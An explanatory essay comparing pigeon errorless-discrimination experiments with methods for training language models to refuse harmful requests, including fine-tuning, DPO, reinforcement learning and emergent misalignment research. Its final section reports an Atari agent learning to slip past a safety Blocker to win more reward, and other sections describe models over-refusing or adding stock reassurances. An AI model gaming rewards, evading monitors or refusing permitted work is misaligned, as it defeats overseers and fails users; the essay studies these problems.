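# Errorless discrimination training as a way to teach language models to refuse harmful requests

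## How errorless discrimination training works

Errorless discrimination training is a method from the experimental study of animal behaviour. It teaches an animal to respond to one stimulus and not to another, and is arranged so that the animal makes almost no wrong responses while learning. The proposal is to train language models the same way, so that they learn which requests to refuse without first writing harmful answers for trainers to correct.

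Most of the evidence comes from pigeons, and most of it dates from the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Charles Ferster had worked on the general idea in the 1950s as part of a study of effective teaching, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner blamed a learner's mistakes on a teaching programme that moved too fast from step to step or assumed a skill the learner lacked. Herbert Terrace's pigeon experiments of 1963 gave the idea its standard laboratory form. Much of the later work extends those experiments or tries to repeat them, sometimes without success.

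### A pigeon and a lit key

The usual experiment puts a hungry pigeon in a small chamber. One wall has a key, which is a disc the bird can peck. A lamp behind the key lights it alternately red and green. Pecking the key brings grain when it is red and nothing when it is green.

Delivering grain for a peck is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the response more frequent. Withholding the grain is extinction, which makes the response die out over time. Red is the S+, the stimulus in whose presence pecking is reinforced, and green is the S−, the stimulus in whose presence it is not. A bird that pecks at red but not green has learned a discrimination, which means only that it responds differently to two kinds of stimulus. Colour then has stimulus control over pecking. Stimulus control is the degree to which a feature of the stimulus determines whether the bird pecks.

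In this literature, an error is a response to S−. De Melo, dos Santos Carmo and Hanna (2014) use the word this way in their review, *Ensino Sem Erro e Aprendizagem de Discriminação*, and count responses to S+ as correct. A bird that never pecked at anything would make no errors, and neither would a language model that refused every request, so an error count means little unless the bird or model also responds steadily to S+.

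In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further, much smaller training that shapes how the model behaves, for instance by having it imitate example answers. A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. A false refusal declines a request that the model should have answered, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Benign requests correspond to the pigeon's S+, harmful requests to its S−, and giving the user what they asked for to its peck.

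### Why errors looked necessary

In ordinary training, a pigeon makes many errors. Rewarding it with grain for pecking a red key also strengthens pecking at similar lit keys, which is called generalisation. A pigeon that has learned to peck red will therefore peck green too at first, and will stop only after many pecks at green have gone unrewarded.

Two of the leading learning theorists of the mid-twentieth century, Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, built that sequence into an account of how discrimination works. Krips (1971), in *"Errorless" Discrimination Learning and Transfer in the Mentally Retarded*, sets out its postulates. Each rewarded response adds excitatory strength to the stimulus that was present, and each unrewarded response adds inhibitory strength. Both kinds of strength spread to similar stimuli. What the animal does depends on the sum, so that for any stimulus s

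tendency to respond to s = E(s) − I(s),

where E is the accumulated excitation and I the accumulated inhibition.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training on red has built an excitation of 10 at red, which spreads to give 6 at green. When the bird first sees the green key, its tendency to peck it is 6. Each unrewarded peck adds a little to the inhibition, I(green), and the pecking stops when I(green) gets close to 6. If the bird never pecks green, I(green) stays at zero and the tendency stays at 6. On this account, then, a bird should be unable to learn the discrimination without making errors, because only errors build inhibition.

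Other findings had already cast doubt on the idea that a learner must make a fixed number of errors. The more alike S+ and S− are, the more training an animal needs to tell them apart. Krips cites a 1959 experiment in which Hanson found this pattern after training four groups of pigeons on pairs of hues at different distances. This suggests starting with a pair that is far apart. Lawrence had tried this with rats in 1952, in an experiment that *Étude de la procédure de stimulus fading dans l'apprentissage d'une discrimination visuelle* (Bertolino, 2019) describes in detail. All the rats eventually had to distinguish two greys of nearly equal brightness. One group trained on that hard pair from the start. Another began with a very light and a very dark stimulus, then switched directly to the hard pair. A third group made a similar switch from a pair only slightly easier than the final one.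 For the remaining rats, Lawrence began with the very light and very dark stimuli and brought them closer in brightness every ten trials.

The rats given a gradual transition made a smaller percentage of errors than the others through the end of training. Too abrupt a switch produced an immediate burst of errors. The gradual transition reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and Lawrence's experiment left open the question of timing. Skinner had reported in 1938 that the number of errors also depended on how much practice an animal had with S+ alone before S− appeared.

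### The red-green experiment

Terrace's first paper of 1963, *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"*, tested timing and gradualness in a single design. All the pigeons had the same task, with red as S+ and green as S−, but the green key first appeared at different times and in different forms for different birds.

In the common arrangement, as Bertolino describes it, red and green periods alternated. During red periods, pecking brought food at unpredictable intervals, which keeps a pigeon pecking at a steady rate. During green periods, pecking never brought food. A peck at green also delayed the next red period by three minutes, because if the key turned red right after the peck, the return of red and its food might accidentally reward that peck.

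For the early-progressive group, S− was part of training from the first session, starting as an unlit key presented for 5 seconds at a time. Within that session, Terrace lengthened the dark periods from 5 to 30 seconds. He then returned the duration to 5 seconds and raised the brightness in steps, from dark to a green as bright as the red. Once the green was at full brightness, he lengthened its duration from 5 to 30 seconds. He increased it from 30 to 90 seconds in the second session, and from 90 seconds to 3 minutes in the third. By then the birds faced the full task, with green differing from red only in colour. Terrace never increased brightness and duration together, so while the green was growing brighter, the birds had only 5 seconds at a time in which to make a mistake.

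The early-constant group also saw S− from the start, but as a green key that was immediately at full strength. The two late groups first had 21 sessions with only the red key. The late-progressive birds then went through the gradual introduction, while the late-constant birds saw the green key at full strength immediately.

| Group | When S− first appeared | Form in which it appeared | Responses to S− |
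|---|---|---|---|
| Early-progressive | First session | Dark and brief, then brighter and longer in steps | At most 13 per bird |
| Early-constant | First session | Full strength at once | More than early-progressive |
| Late-progressive | After 21 sessions of red only | Dark and brief, then brighter and longer in steps | More than early-progressive |
| Late-constant | After 21 sessions of red only | Full strength at once | The most of any group |

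According to Bertolino, no early-progressive bird pecked at S− more than 13 times, and most of those pecks fell in the first session. The late-constant arrangement, which introduced green once the bird was pecking reliably at red, is close to how experimenters had always done it. Birds on the conventional procedure averaged more than 3,000 responses to the green key over 28 sessions. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with a handful of birds in each group.

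In the same paper, Terrace also tested a version with separate trials instead of long alternating periods. A trial began when the key lit up and ended with a peck, or after five seconds without one, and every peck at red earned food. This time the green key stayed on for a fixed half-second while its brightness rose to match the red, and then its duration grew to five seconds. The early-progressive birds in this version made at most 8 errors, so the exact sequence of steps and the pattern of reward do not seem to matter very much.

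The word "errorless" overstates the results, and writers use it with varying strictness. Krips reports that twelve out of twelve early-progressive cases learned red from green without any errors, which conflicts with Bertolino's maximum of 13. But Krips also notes that Terrace's term need not mean perfect responding, only something close to it, with fewer responses to S− than ordinary training would produce. By the mid-1970s researchers were using an explicit threshold. Robinson, Foster and Bridges (1976), in *Errorless learning in newborn chicks*, count a discrimination as errorless if the animal responds to S− no more than 40 times. A chick's pecks at a green disc are harmless, but whether a similar allowance makes sense for a model's harmful answers depends on who, if anyone, could read them.

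The exact figure matters less for the theory, because a bird with only a handful of unrewarded pecks has had almost no opportunity to build up inhibition in the way Hull and Spence described, yet it still discriminated very well. De Melo and colleagues report that Terrace went further, concluding that a discrimination can and should be learned without errors, because birds with a history of errors kept making them and also showed emotional side effects. Other researchers disputed the stronger claims Terrace later made about these side effects.

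### From colours to lines

Pigeons easily tell red from green. In a second experiment the same year, Terrace tested whether a bird that had learned this discrimination could transfer it to a vertical line (S+) and a horizontal line (S−), again without making errors.

Krips describes how Terrace trained birds that already pecked at red and ignored green to discriminate between lines. Terrace laid a vertical line over the red key and a horizontal line over the green one, so that each line always appeared with a colour the bird knew how to respond to. The colours then gradually faded until only the lines remained. A bird that still pecked at the vertical line and ignored the horizontal one had learned to discriminate by line instead of colour, without having to find out by trial and error that pecking at the horizontal line went unrewarded.

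When Terrace left out the fading, or switched abruptly from colours to lines, the birds made errors, even though they had learned to tell red from green without any. Birds that learned the lines with errors also showed a permanent impairment in how quickly they responded, no matter how few errors they had made in their first discrimination.

This experiment used gradual change differently from the red-green one, in which the S− itself grew from a faint form into its final form. Here both lines were at full strength from the moment they appeared, and the colours were faded out. The colours served as a prompt, an extra cue that secures the right response for the time being, and they had to be withdrawn slowly enough. While the colours are bright, the bird can get every trial right without looking at the lines, so a perfect record during the overlap is weak evidence of learning. The experimenter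 can tell whether the bird is responding to the lines only when the colours are nearly gone, and the trials without colour provide the evidence that matters.

### Early and gradual

The results from the four groups in the red-green experiment show that the technique depends on two conditions. First, S− must be introduced before the animal has practised the response at length on S+. Second, S− must start in a form that the animal does not respond to and change in small steps into the form that it must eventually ignore. The early-constant birds had only the first condition and the late-progressive birds had only the second, and both groups did worse than the birds that had both.

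The theory that the experiment challenged still offers a fairly simple explanation of why early introduction should matter. Twenty-one sessions of pecking at a red key for food build up a strong habit, which spreads to whatever resembles that key. The habit is therefore at its strongest when a green key is introduced in the twenty-second session, whereas in the first session there is much less of it to spread.

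Gradual change depends on starting with an S− that the learner already leaves alone. A bird that has learned to peck a lit key has little inclination to peck a dark one, and in the chick experiment by Robinson and colleagues, no bird struck the dark key while it was learning to peck the red one. The trainer therefore does not have to teach the first non-response, only maintain it as the stimulus changes. De Melo and colleagues make this a general rule of errorless teaching, which is to begin with stimuli that already produce different behaviour and then shrink the difference between them in steps. If a step is too large, the new form of S− looks enough like S+ to draw a peck, and the procedure loses its advantage.

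Krips doubts that these two conditions can be cleanly separated. Terrace treated the dim key as an S− from its first appearance, but nobody knows when the animal begins to notice it. To the bird, an unlit key may be just a gap between red periods. In that case, green is effectively introduced partway through the brightness steps, at a moment that no one can measure and that may differ from bird to bird. Krips concludes that fading has two components, brightness and time of introduction, and that only brightness can be quantified. The early-progressive birds still learned with very few errors, but the objection makes it harder to say how early the S− must be introduced.

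A more basic worry is that fading may merely exploit something the animal learned before the experiment. An adult pigeon has spent its life pecking at things, only some of which were food, and it may have learned long ago, through many errors, to stop responding when a promising stimulus goes away. Lashley and Wade made a similar argument in 1946, claiming that an animal will not hold back selectively from other stimuli until it has experienced the difference in reward between them. If they were right, the animal would still have made the errors, but earlier in its life, when no one was recording them.

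Robinson and colleagues tested the idea on nine newly hatched chicks. They taught the chicks to peck a red key for food, then introduced green as S− in the five-second interval after each feeding. For three chicks, the green appeared at full intensity from the start. For the other six, it began at zero intensity, and the experimenters brightened it by lowering the resistance in the lamp's circuit. They lowered it by 25 ohms at every fifth feeding until they had removed 300 ohms, then continued in steps of 10 ohms as the green approached full intensity. A peck at S− restarted the five-second timer and delayed the return of red.

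All six chicks on the gradual procedure met the 40-response threshold and then completed five sessions in a row without pecking the green key at full intensity. The three chicks introduced to green at full intensity made more than five times as many errors. Their errors fell over 13 sessions, but none seemed likely to complete five error-free sessions in a row.

The experiment is strong evidence that errorless learning does not need a long history of trial and error, although it used only nine chicks, and even a newly hatched chick has had a day or two of pecking. It also isolates gradual introduction, one of Terrace's two conditions. All nine chicks first saw green equally early, right after they had learned to peck, so the fivefold difference must come from the gradual introduction. The experiment did not test the effect of timing, for which Terrace's late groups remain the main evidence.

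Robinson and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear in 1976 why fading works. They had ruled out one explanation without offering another.

### How often it works

The technique did not always work as well in later attempts as it had with chicks, so it is not among the most dependable in the psychology of learning.

The largest set of failures is in pigeons, the species in which Terrace had succeeded. Karpicke and Hearst reported in 1975 that only 9 of their 61 pigeons on a fading procedure (about 15 per cent) learned a colour discrimination errorlessly. Robinson and colleagues, who cite this figure, take their 40-response threshold partly from the same paper, so a stricter definition of "errorless" cannot explain the difference in results between the two laboratories. Robinson and colleagues also list R. H. Haude's 1973 paper, *Failure to establish errorless discrimination in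 monkeys*, among the reports of difficulty in getting errorless learning from fading. Krips tried fading with children with intellectual disabilities and found that more of them learned the task, but that they made more errors while learning it.

Other studies succeeded, generally on a small scale. In *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* (1976), two of three early-progressive pigeons learned to tell red from green without errors, while all three late-constant pigeons made errors. One failure among three birds given the favourable treatment is not reassuring. The study also compared birds trained under both of Terrace's conditions with birds trained under neither, so it cannot show which condition reduced the errors.

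*Errorless learning of a conditional temporal discrimination* (2011) applied the method to a different kind of problem, in which pigeons had to judge how long a signal had lasted. They got food for pecking a red key on the left after a two-second signal, or a green key on the right after a ten-second signal. Birds trained with the errorless procedure made significantly fewer errors than birds that learned by trial and error. When the experimenters added a delay between the signal and the choice, the errorless group also seemed to perform better after long signals. The two groups performed alike on signals of intermediate length and when the experimenters reversed the rules.

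The timing task is closer to refusal than Terrace's experiments are in one respect. Terrace's birds had to do nothing in the presence of S−, but a language model has to write some reply to a harmful request, so it must learn to produce a refusal. The 2011 pigeons similarly had a correct key for each kind of signal and received food for using it. It is mildly encouraging that errorless training can reduce errors in a task of this form, though whether the resemblance matters for models is untested.

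It is unclear why some experiments succeeded and others failed. A difference in species could explain the failure with monkeys, but not the one with the 61 pigeons. Step size is an obvious possible cause, because a trainer cannot know in advance how large a step an animal will tolerate, and a schedule that suits one bird may be too quick for another. Skinner's view that an error means a badly designed programme can explain any such failure afterwards, so it does little to predict one. Psychologists doing basic research largely lost interest in the subject after the 1970s, though work on teaching and memory rehabilitation continued, so nobody ran the large, careful replication needed to resolve the conflict between the laboratories.

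The evidence suggests that early and gradual introduction can produce learning with almost no errors, but often does not. The 13 pecks made by the worst bird in Terrace's early-progressive group should not be taken as the expected result. A developer who borrowed the technique should expect fewer errors than usual at best, and should count them.

### What carries over to a language model

Both conditions have a rough counterpart in the training of a model, and neither counterpart is straightforward.

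Early introduction would mean showing the model harmful requests, and refusals of them, before its habit of answering was strong. A developer who pretrains a model, fine-tunes it to be helpful, and only then teaches it to refuse is using something that looks like a late condition. By then the model has had a lot of practice at answering questions, and harmful requests resemble benign ones in most respects. The comparison with Terrace's late groups is untested. It also has an obvious weakness, because a pigeon in its first session has no established response to green keys, while a pretrained model may already have read many harmful requests along with the answers people gave them.

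Gradual change is harder to translate to language models. Terrace could raise the brightness of S− smoothly from nothing to full strength without altering the colour that the bird had to learn, and the bird already left the dimmest stimulus alone. A trainer of language models would need a form of harmful request that the model already declines, and a way to move in small steps from there to the requests it does not yet decline. The trainer might start with blatant requests and make them gradually less blatant. But a less blatant request is often less clearly harmful too, whereas a dim green key is still green. The right response to a request may therefore change along the way, which it never did for Terrace's S−.

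Published experiments on language models have tested parts of this procedure separately. Researchers have shown a model harmful material early in training, ordered examples from easy to hard, and put a rule in the model's instructions and later removed it. No published experiment appears to have combined these parts, introducing harmful requests both early and gradually and counting the harmful answers the model gives during training.

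## What counts as an error when the learner is a language model

When a pigeon pecks the green key, the peck is the wrong behaviour, the event the bird learns from, and the experimenter's only sign that the bird was inclined to peck, so counting pecks measures all three. With a language model, these three can occur separately. A model can learn from text that someone else wrote, and a developer can calculate how likely the model is to write a harmful answer without letting it write one. "Errorless" could therefore mean several things for a model, some much easier to achieve than others.

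### Three kinds of error

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network. The most obvious error is for the model to write out instructions during training. A second is for the training data to contain such instructions, whoever wrote them. A third is for the model to place probability on harmful text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its reply, it would probably comply, even if nobody ever has it write the reply.

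After pretraining, a developer can keep harmful answers and harmful text out of training entirely, but cannot reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero. The formula that produces the probabilities gives every token a value above zero, so training can only make a harmful answer extremely unlikely.

### Learning from an answer the model never gave

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, here refusals that somebody wrote or selected in advance. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, sets out the standard formulas. The model computes a score z for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

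p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training then reduces a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. If the next token in the example answer is y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

To see what training does to each token, differentiate the loss with respect to that token's score:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

Here t_i is the target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, and each training step moves the scores in the opposite direction.

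Suppose that after the wifi request the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "Sure", 0.30 to "Sorry" and 0.10 to everything else, and that the example answer begins with "Sorry". The gradient is 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 for "Sorry", so training pushes "Sure" down and "Sorry" up. This happens even though the model never wrote "Sure", and even if the word appears nowhere in the training data. The gradient for "Sure" equals its current probability, so if that probability later falls to 0.01, the gradient does too.

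Hull and Spence held that only errors build inhibition, so Terrace's result was a puzzle for their theory. The puzzle doesn't arise when a language model learns by imitation, because imitation makes a competing response less likely even if the model has never produced it, as long as the model gives it some probability.

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals is almost trivially errorless, because the model produces no answers during training and therefore no harmful ones. Terrace's birds, by contrast, could have pecked at green and mostly did not. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to pause training at intervals, have the model respond to some harmful requests, and count how many it complied with.

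### Where the harmful text comes from

Training a model simply to imitate refusals requires measuring only the probability the model assigns to harmful text. Someone still has to supply the refusals, and writing them by hand is slow. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model produce them by correcting harmful answers. In a related method, deliberative alignment, the model writes its own examples with the rules in its prompt.

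Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had generated the rest. The first answers were usually quite harmful. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate model, which had only been pretrained, on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

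The process generated many harmful answers, but the model that was learning to refuse did not write them, and its training data contained the corrections instead of the first drafts. However, the data included revisions from every round, and the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content but not all of it. Still, the nearest equivalent in Terrace's laboratory would be one pigeon making the mistakes and another learning from the corrected record, which nobody knows how to do.

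Someone has to keep a compliant model available to write the first drafts. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* that models with safety training are poorly suited to this kind of work because their fixed refusal habits stop developers from adapting them to a new policy.

Constitutional AI also has a second stage, which is not errorless in the same sense because the learner writes its own answers and some are harmful. The newly fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one. These choices are combined with human judgements of helpfulness to train a scoring model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Models trained this way were significantly more harmless than those that had only the supervised stage. This is some evidence that a learner benefits from producing its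 own answers, although the second stage also added many new prompts and further training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls as this gap widens:

ln p(preferred) − ln p(rejected)

The natural pair for refusal training is a refusal and a harmful answer, so the training data includes harmful text. The learner may have written that text earlier, or the developer may have taken it from an existing collection.

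Pairing a good refusal with a worse one to avoid using harmful text can make a model refuse much less often, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They had two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, each write two answers to a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a separate scoring model to break ties. The models already refused fairly often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it cut Llama's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

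This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the preferred refusal drops from 0.40 to 0.20 while that of the rejected answer drops from 0.20 to 0.02. The refusal was twice as likely as the rejected answer and is now ten times as likely, so the loss has improved. But the probability of all other answers has risen from 0.40 to 0.78, and some of those answers are harmful.

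Which responses gain the lost probability depends on how the model represents the two answers internally. Training moves the model along the difference between those representations. If both answers are refusals, most of what they share cancels out, and what remains may have little to do with refusing. Razin and colleagues showed this with single words by training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

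They then trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and separately only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, raised refusal rates instead. Those pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Adding an imitation term to the loss also raised refusal rates, but by less. These results suggest that removing harmful text from the pairs is a poor way to make DPO errorless, though Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always fails this way, and many developers have used it successfully.

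The most blatantly harmful text may not make the best rejected answer either. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, traces a similar instability to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns a very low probability. DPO has a built-in factor that should weaken the push against such answers, but the push often remains too strong. If both findings carry over to refusal training, the rejected answer should differ clearly from the refusal and still be something the model might plausibly write. Developers have also tried ordering DPO pairs from easy to hard, which is closer to fading.

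In reinforcement learning on sampled answers, the model writes harmful text throughout training. It answers a request, a grader scores the answer, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A harmful answer can get a low score only if the model writes it.

Every method here requires the model to assign some probability to harmful text, because otherwise there would be nothing to correct. The methods differ in their other requirements.

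| Method | Harmful answers produced | Harmful text in the training data | Who writes the harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | None | None needed | Nobody |
| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | Many, by a helper model | Traces left in the revised answers | The helper model |
| Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning stage | Some, by the learner | The learner's own answers, scored low | The learner |
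| DPO | Usually some, before training | Yes, as rejected answers | The learner, another model or a person |
| Reinforcement learning on sampled answers | Yes, by the learner throughout | The learner's own answers, scored low | The learner |

### When harmful answers are rare

Another difficulty with reinforcement learning is that errors become scarce as the model improves. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests 1 per cent of the time. The trainer samples 16 answers to each request, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. In a common family of methods, the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 answers.

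If one of the 16 answers is harmful, the average is 15/16. The harmful answer gets a signal of −15/16 and each refusal gets +1/16, so training makes harmful answers less likely. If all 16 are refusals, the average is 1 and every answer gets a signal of zero. The chance of that is

0.99^16 ≈ 0.85

so about 85 per cent of the groups teach the model nothing about refusing. Over 100,000 samples, or 6,250 groups, some 5,320 groups are wasted. The model meanwhile writes about 1,000 harmful answers, which fall in the remaining 930 or so.

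When the harmful rate drops to 0.1 per cent, more than 98 per cent of groups are uninformative. Larger groups help, but they take more compute. The trainer needs 69 samples per request for an even chance of catching at least one harmful answer when the rate is 1 per cent, and 693 when it is 0.1 per cent.

These figures are based on the assumption that the model is equally likely to comply with every request. It might instead nearly always comply with a few requests and nearly always refuse the rest. At the extreme, if it always complies with 1 per cent of requests and never with the others, no group contains both kinds of answer, so the model learns nothing even though it still writes 1,000 harmful answers. Real graders may also score tone or clarity. A group of 16 refusals would then produce a signal, but only about how to refuse.

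Imitation does not have this problem to the same degree. A token with a probability of 0.01 receives a push of 0.01 every time the model trains on a refusal, which is small but does not depend on luck. A developer who wants few harmful answers during training therefore has good reason to do as much as possible by imitation first. Bai and colleagues give a similar reason for their supervised stage, which was meant to shift the model's answers in advance so that less exploration would be needed later.

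If 1,000 harmful answers are just text that an automated grader scores and the developer deletes, they hurt nobody directly. They might hurt someone if the model can send emails or run commands on a live system. Another, older worry is that the learner gets better at whatever it practises.

### Whether practising an error strengthens it

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form, the rule is

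change in connection = learning rate × activity of first neuron × activity of second neuron

Hebbian learning does not depend on whether a response was correct, so it strengthens whatever the learner does, including mistakes. This is one of the usual explanations of why errorless teaching might work.

McCandliss, Fiez and colleagues (2002), in *Success and failure in teaching the [r]–[l] contrast to Japanese adults*, tested the idea on people. Native Japanese speakers often hear English "rock" and "lock" as starting with the same sound. If both words activate the same pattern in the brain, Hebbian learning should strengthen that pattern each time the listener hears either one, so more exposure would only entrench the mistake. The remedy would be to start with exaggerated versions that the listener does hear as different, and gradually make them more natural.

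The experiment had 40 Japanese adults in five groups of eight. Four groups trained for three sessions of about 20 minutes, and the fifth only took the tests. In the adaptive condition, the sounds began exaggerated, then became slightly harder after eight correct responses in a row and easier after any error. In the fixed condition, listeners heard the same difficult pair throughout. One group in each condition was told after every response whether the response was right, and the other was not.

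Without feedback, the results fitted Hebb's rule well. The adaptive group improved substantially more than the untrained group, and the fixed group did not. With feedback, the fixed group learned as well as the adaptive group, and by some measures slightly better. McCandliss and colleagues concluded that the Hebbian account is at best incomplete. They also cautioned that their volunteers were highly motivated adults, who may have tolerated early frustration better than children with language difficulties would. In 2007, Vallabha and McClelland built a network model that combines Hebbian learning with other mechanisms and reproduces many of the results, including the effect of feedback, so the experiment does not rule out Hebbian learning as part of the explanation.

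Language models train with something much closer to feedback. The cross-entropy gradient is a difference between what the model predicted and what it should have predicted, and it can weaken a response as easily as strengthen it. In reinforcement learning the direction depends on the reward. Treating a whole answer as a single choice with probability p, and writing A for its reward minus the average, one step changes the answer's score by

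learning rate × A × (1 − p)

Each time the model gives a harmful answer and the grader catches it, A is negative and that answer becomes less likely. If the grader mistakes the answer for a good one, A is positive and the error gets stronger. The Hebbian argument therefore gives little support to errorless training of language models, and the human experiment suggests that gradual training loses much of its advantage when feedback is reliable. However, the experiment used very small groups and tested speech sounds, which are very different from harmful requests.

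Imitating harmful text, however, can affect a model's behavior beyond that kind of text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on computer code with security flaws made it behave badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The damage therefore depended on the apparent purpose of writing the code as well as on its flaws.

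The 2026 paper proposes a mechanism based on experiments that identified a set of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing those directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad data produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

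Other groups have found part of the same pattern. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately fine-tuned models develop similar internal directions, but leaves open whether the same computation underlies them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow set of harmful data and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a simple loss of refusals, which even a small amount of benign fine-tuning can cause. It also notes that measured rates vary considerably with the judge and threshold. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

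All this is a strong argument against training a model to imitate harmful answers. It is a much weaker argument against letting the model give harmful answers that the grader then penalises, because penalties lower the probability of those answers, whereas imitation raises it. A direct test would train one model to imitate a set of harmful answers, penalise another model for the same answers, and compare how the two behave on unrelated questions.

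### Refusing everything

A pigeon that stopped pecking would go hungry, but the trainer rewards a language model for writing a refusal. If the training requests are all harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and nothing in training rewards it for distinguishing one request from another. The pigeons in the 2011 timing experiment could also have scored perfectly by always pecking the same key if every signal had been long.

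Adding benign requests helps, but how much depends on the penalties. Suppose a harmful answer costs 10 points and a false refusal costs 1, and let h be the share of training requests that are harmful. A model that cannot yet tell the two kinds apart loses 10h points per request on average by answering everything, and 1 − h by refusing everything. Refusing is better whenever

10h > 1 − h

that is, whenever more than one request in eleven is harmful. A model early in training could easily settle on constant refusal. With rewards compared within groups, it could also get stuck there. If it refuses a benign request in all 16 samples, all 16 receive the same low reward, the signal is zero, and it never learns that answering would have been better. The scarcity that makes harmful answers hard to eliminate also makes false refusals hard to undo.

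Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant that always replied "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. Their own earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The people rating its answers had been rewarding evasion. For Constitutional AI, they mixed in a large set of comparisons based on helpfulness, and the resulting model was almost never evasive.

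The model still had a milder version of the same fault. With too much training, it began adding stock phrases to most of its replies to harmful prompts, assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A model can earn reward with a safe phrase that suits every harmful request, without paying much attention to what the request says. Developers should therefore count false refusals too, preferably on benign requests that resemble the harmful ones.

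### Blocking errors before they happen

Researchers tried to train an artificial learner without errors before chatbots were widely used. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, and tried to have the program learn each game without causing any.

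For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, substituted a safe one, and penalized the program. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it permanently replaced the person. To make sure it missed no catastrophic actions, they set it to block anything remotely suspicious and accepted some false alarms. Too strict a threshold would have been like refusing every request, and would have stopped the program from learning the game.

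In Pong and Space Invaders there were no catastrophes, and the program learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the scheme failed to eliminate deaths, although it reduced them fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. The program had an incentive to get past the Blocker, because dying at the right moment let it replay the first level and earn more points than it could on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until the Coyote caught it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise that position. Correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

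Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. Under the argument about penalised gradients, the program should have learned to stop causing them. It learned to avoid them most of the time, but their rate levelled off above zero. In Pong, this happened because the program rarely received the penalty once it rarely made the mistake, and further training eroded what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between about one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate of attempted catastrophes fell. The effect of a penalty can therefore fade, at least if nothing else in training maintains it.

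The human labour was the other obstacle. The time a person must spend is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong that came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. As with the groups of 16 answers, a safer learner makes fewer errors to learn from.

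The title slightly overstates what the method achieved. The program still chose catastrophic actions, but the Blocker kept them from reaching the game. Terrace, by contrast, set up the training so that the bird hardly ever tried to peck. A filter that checks a language model's answers before anyone reads them works like the Blocker. It protects the user, but the model has still written the harmful answer.

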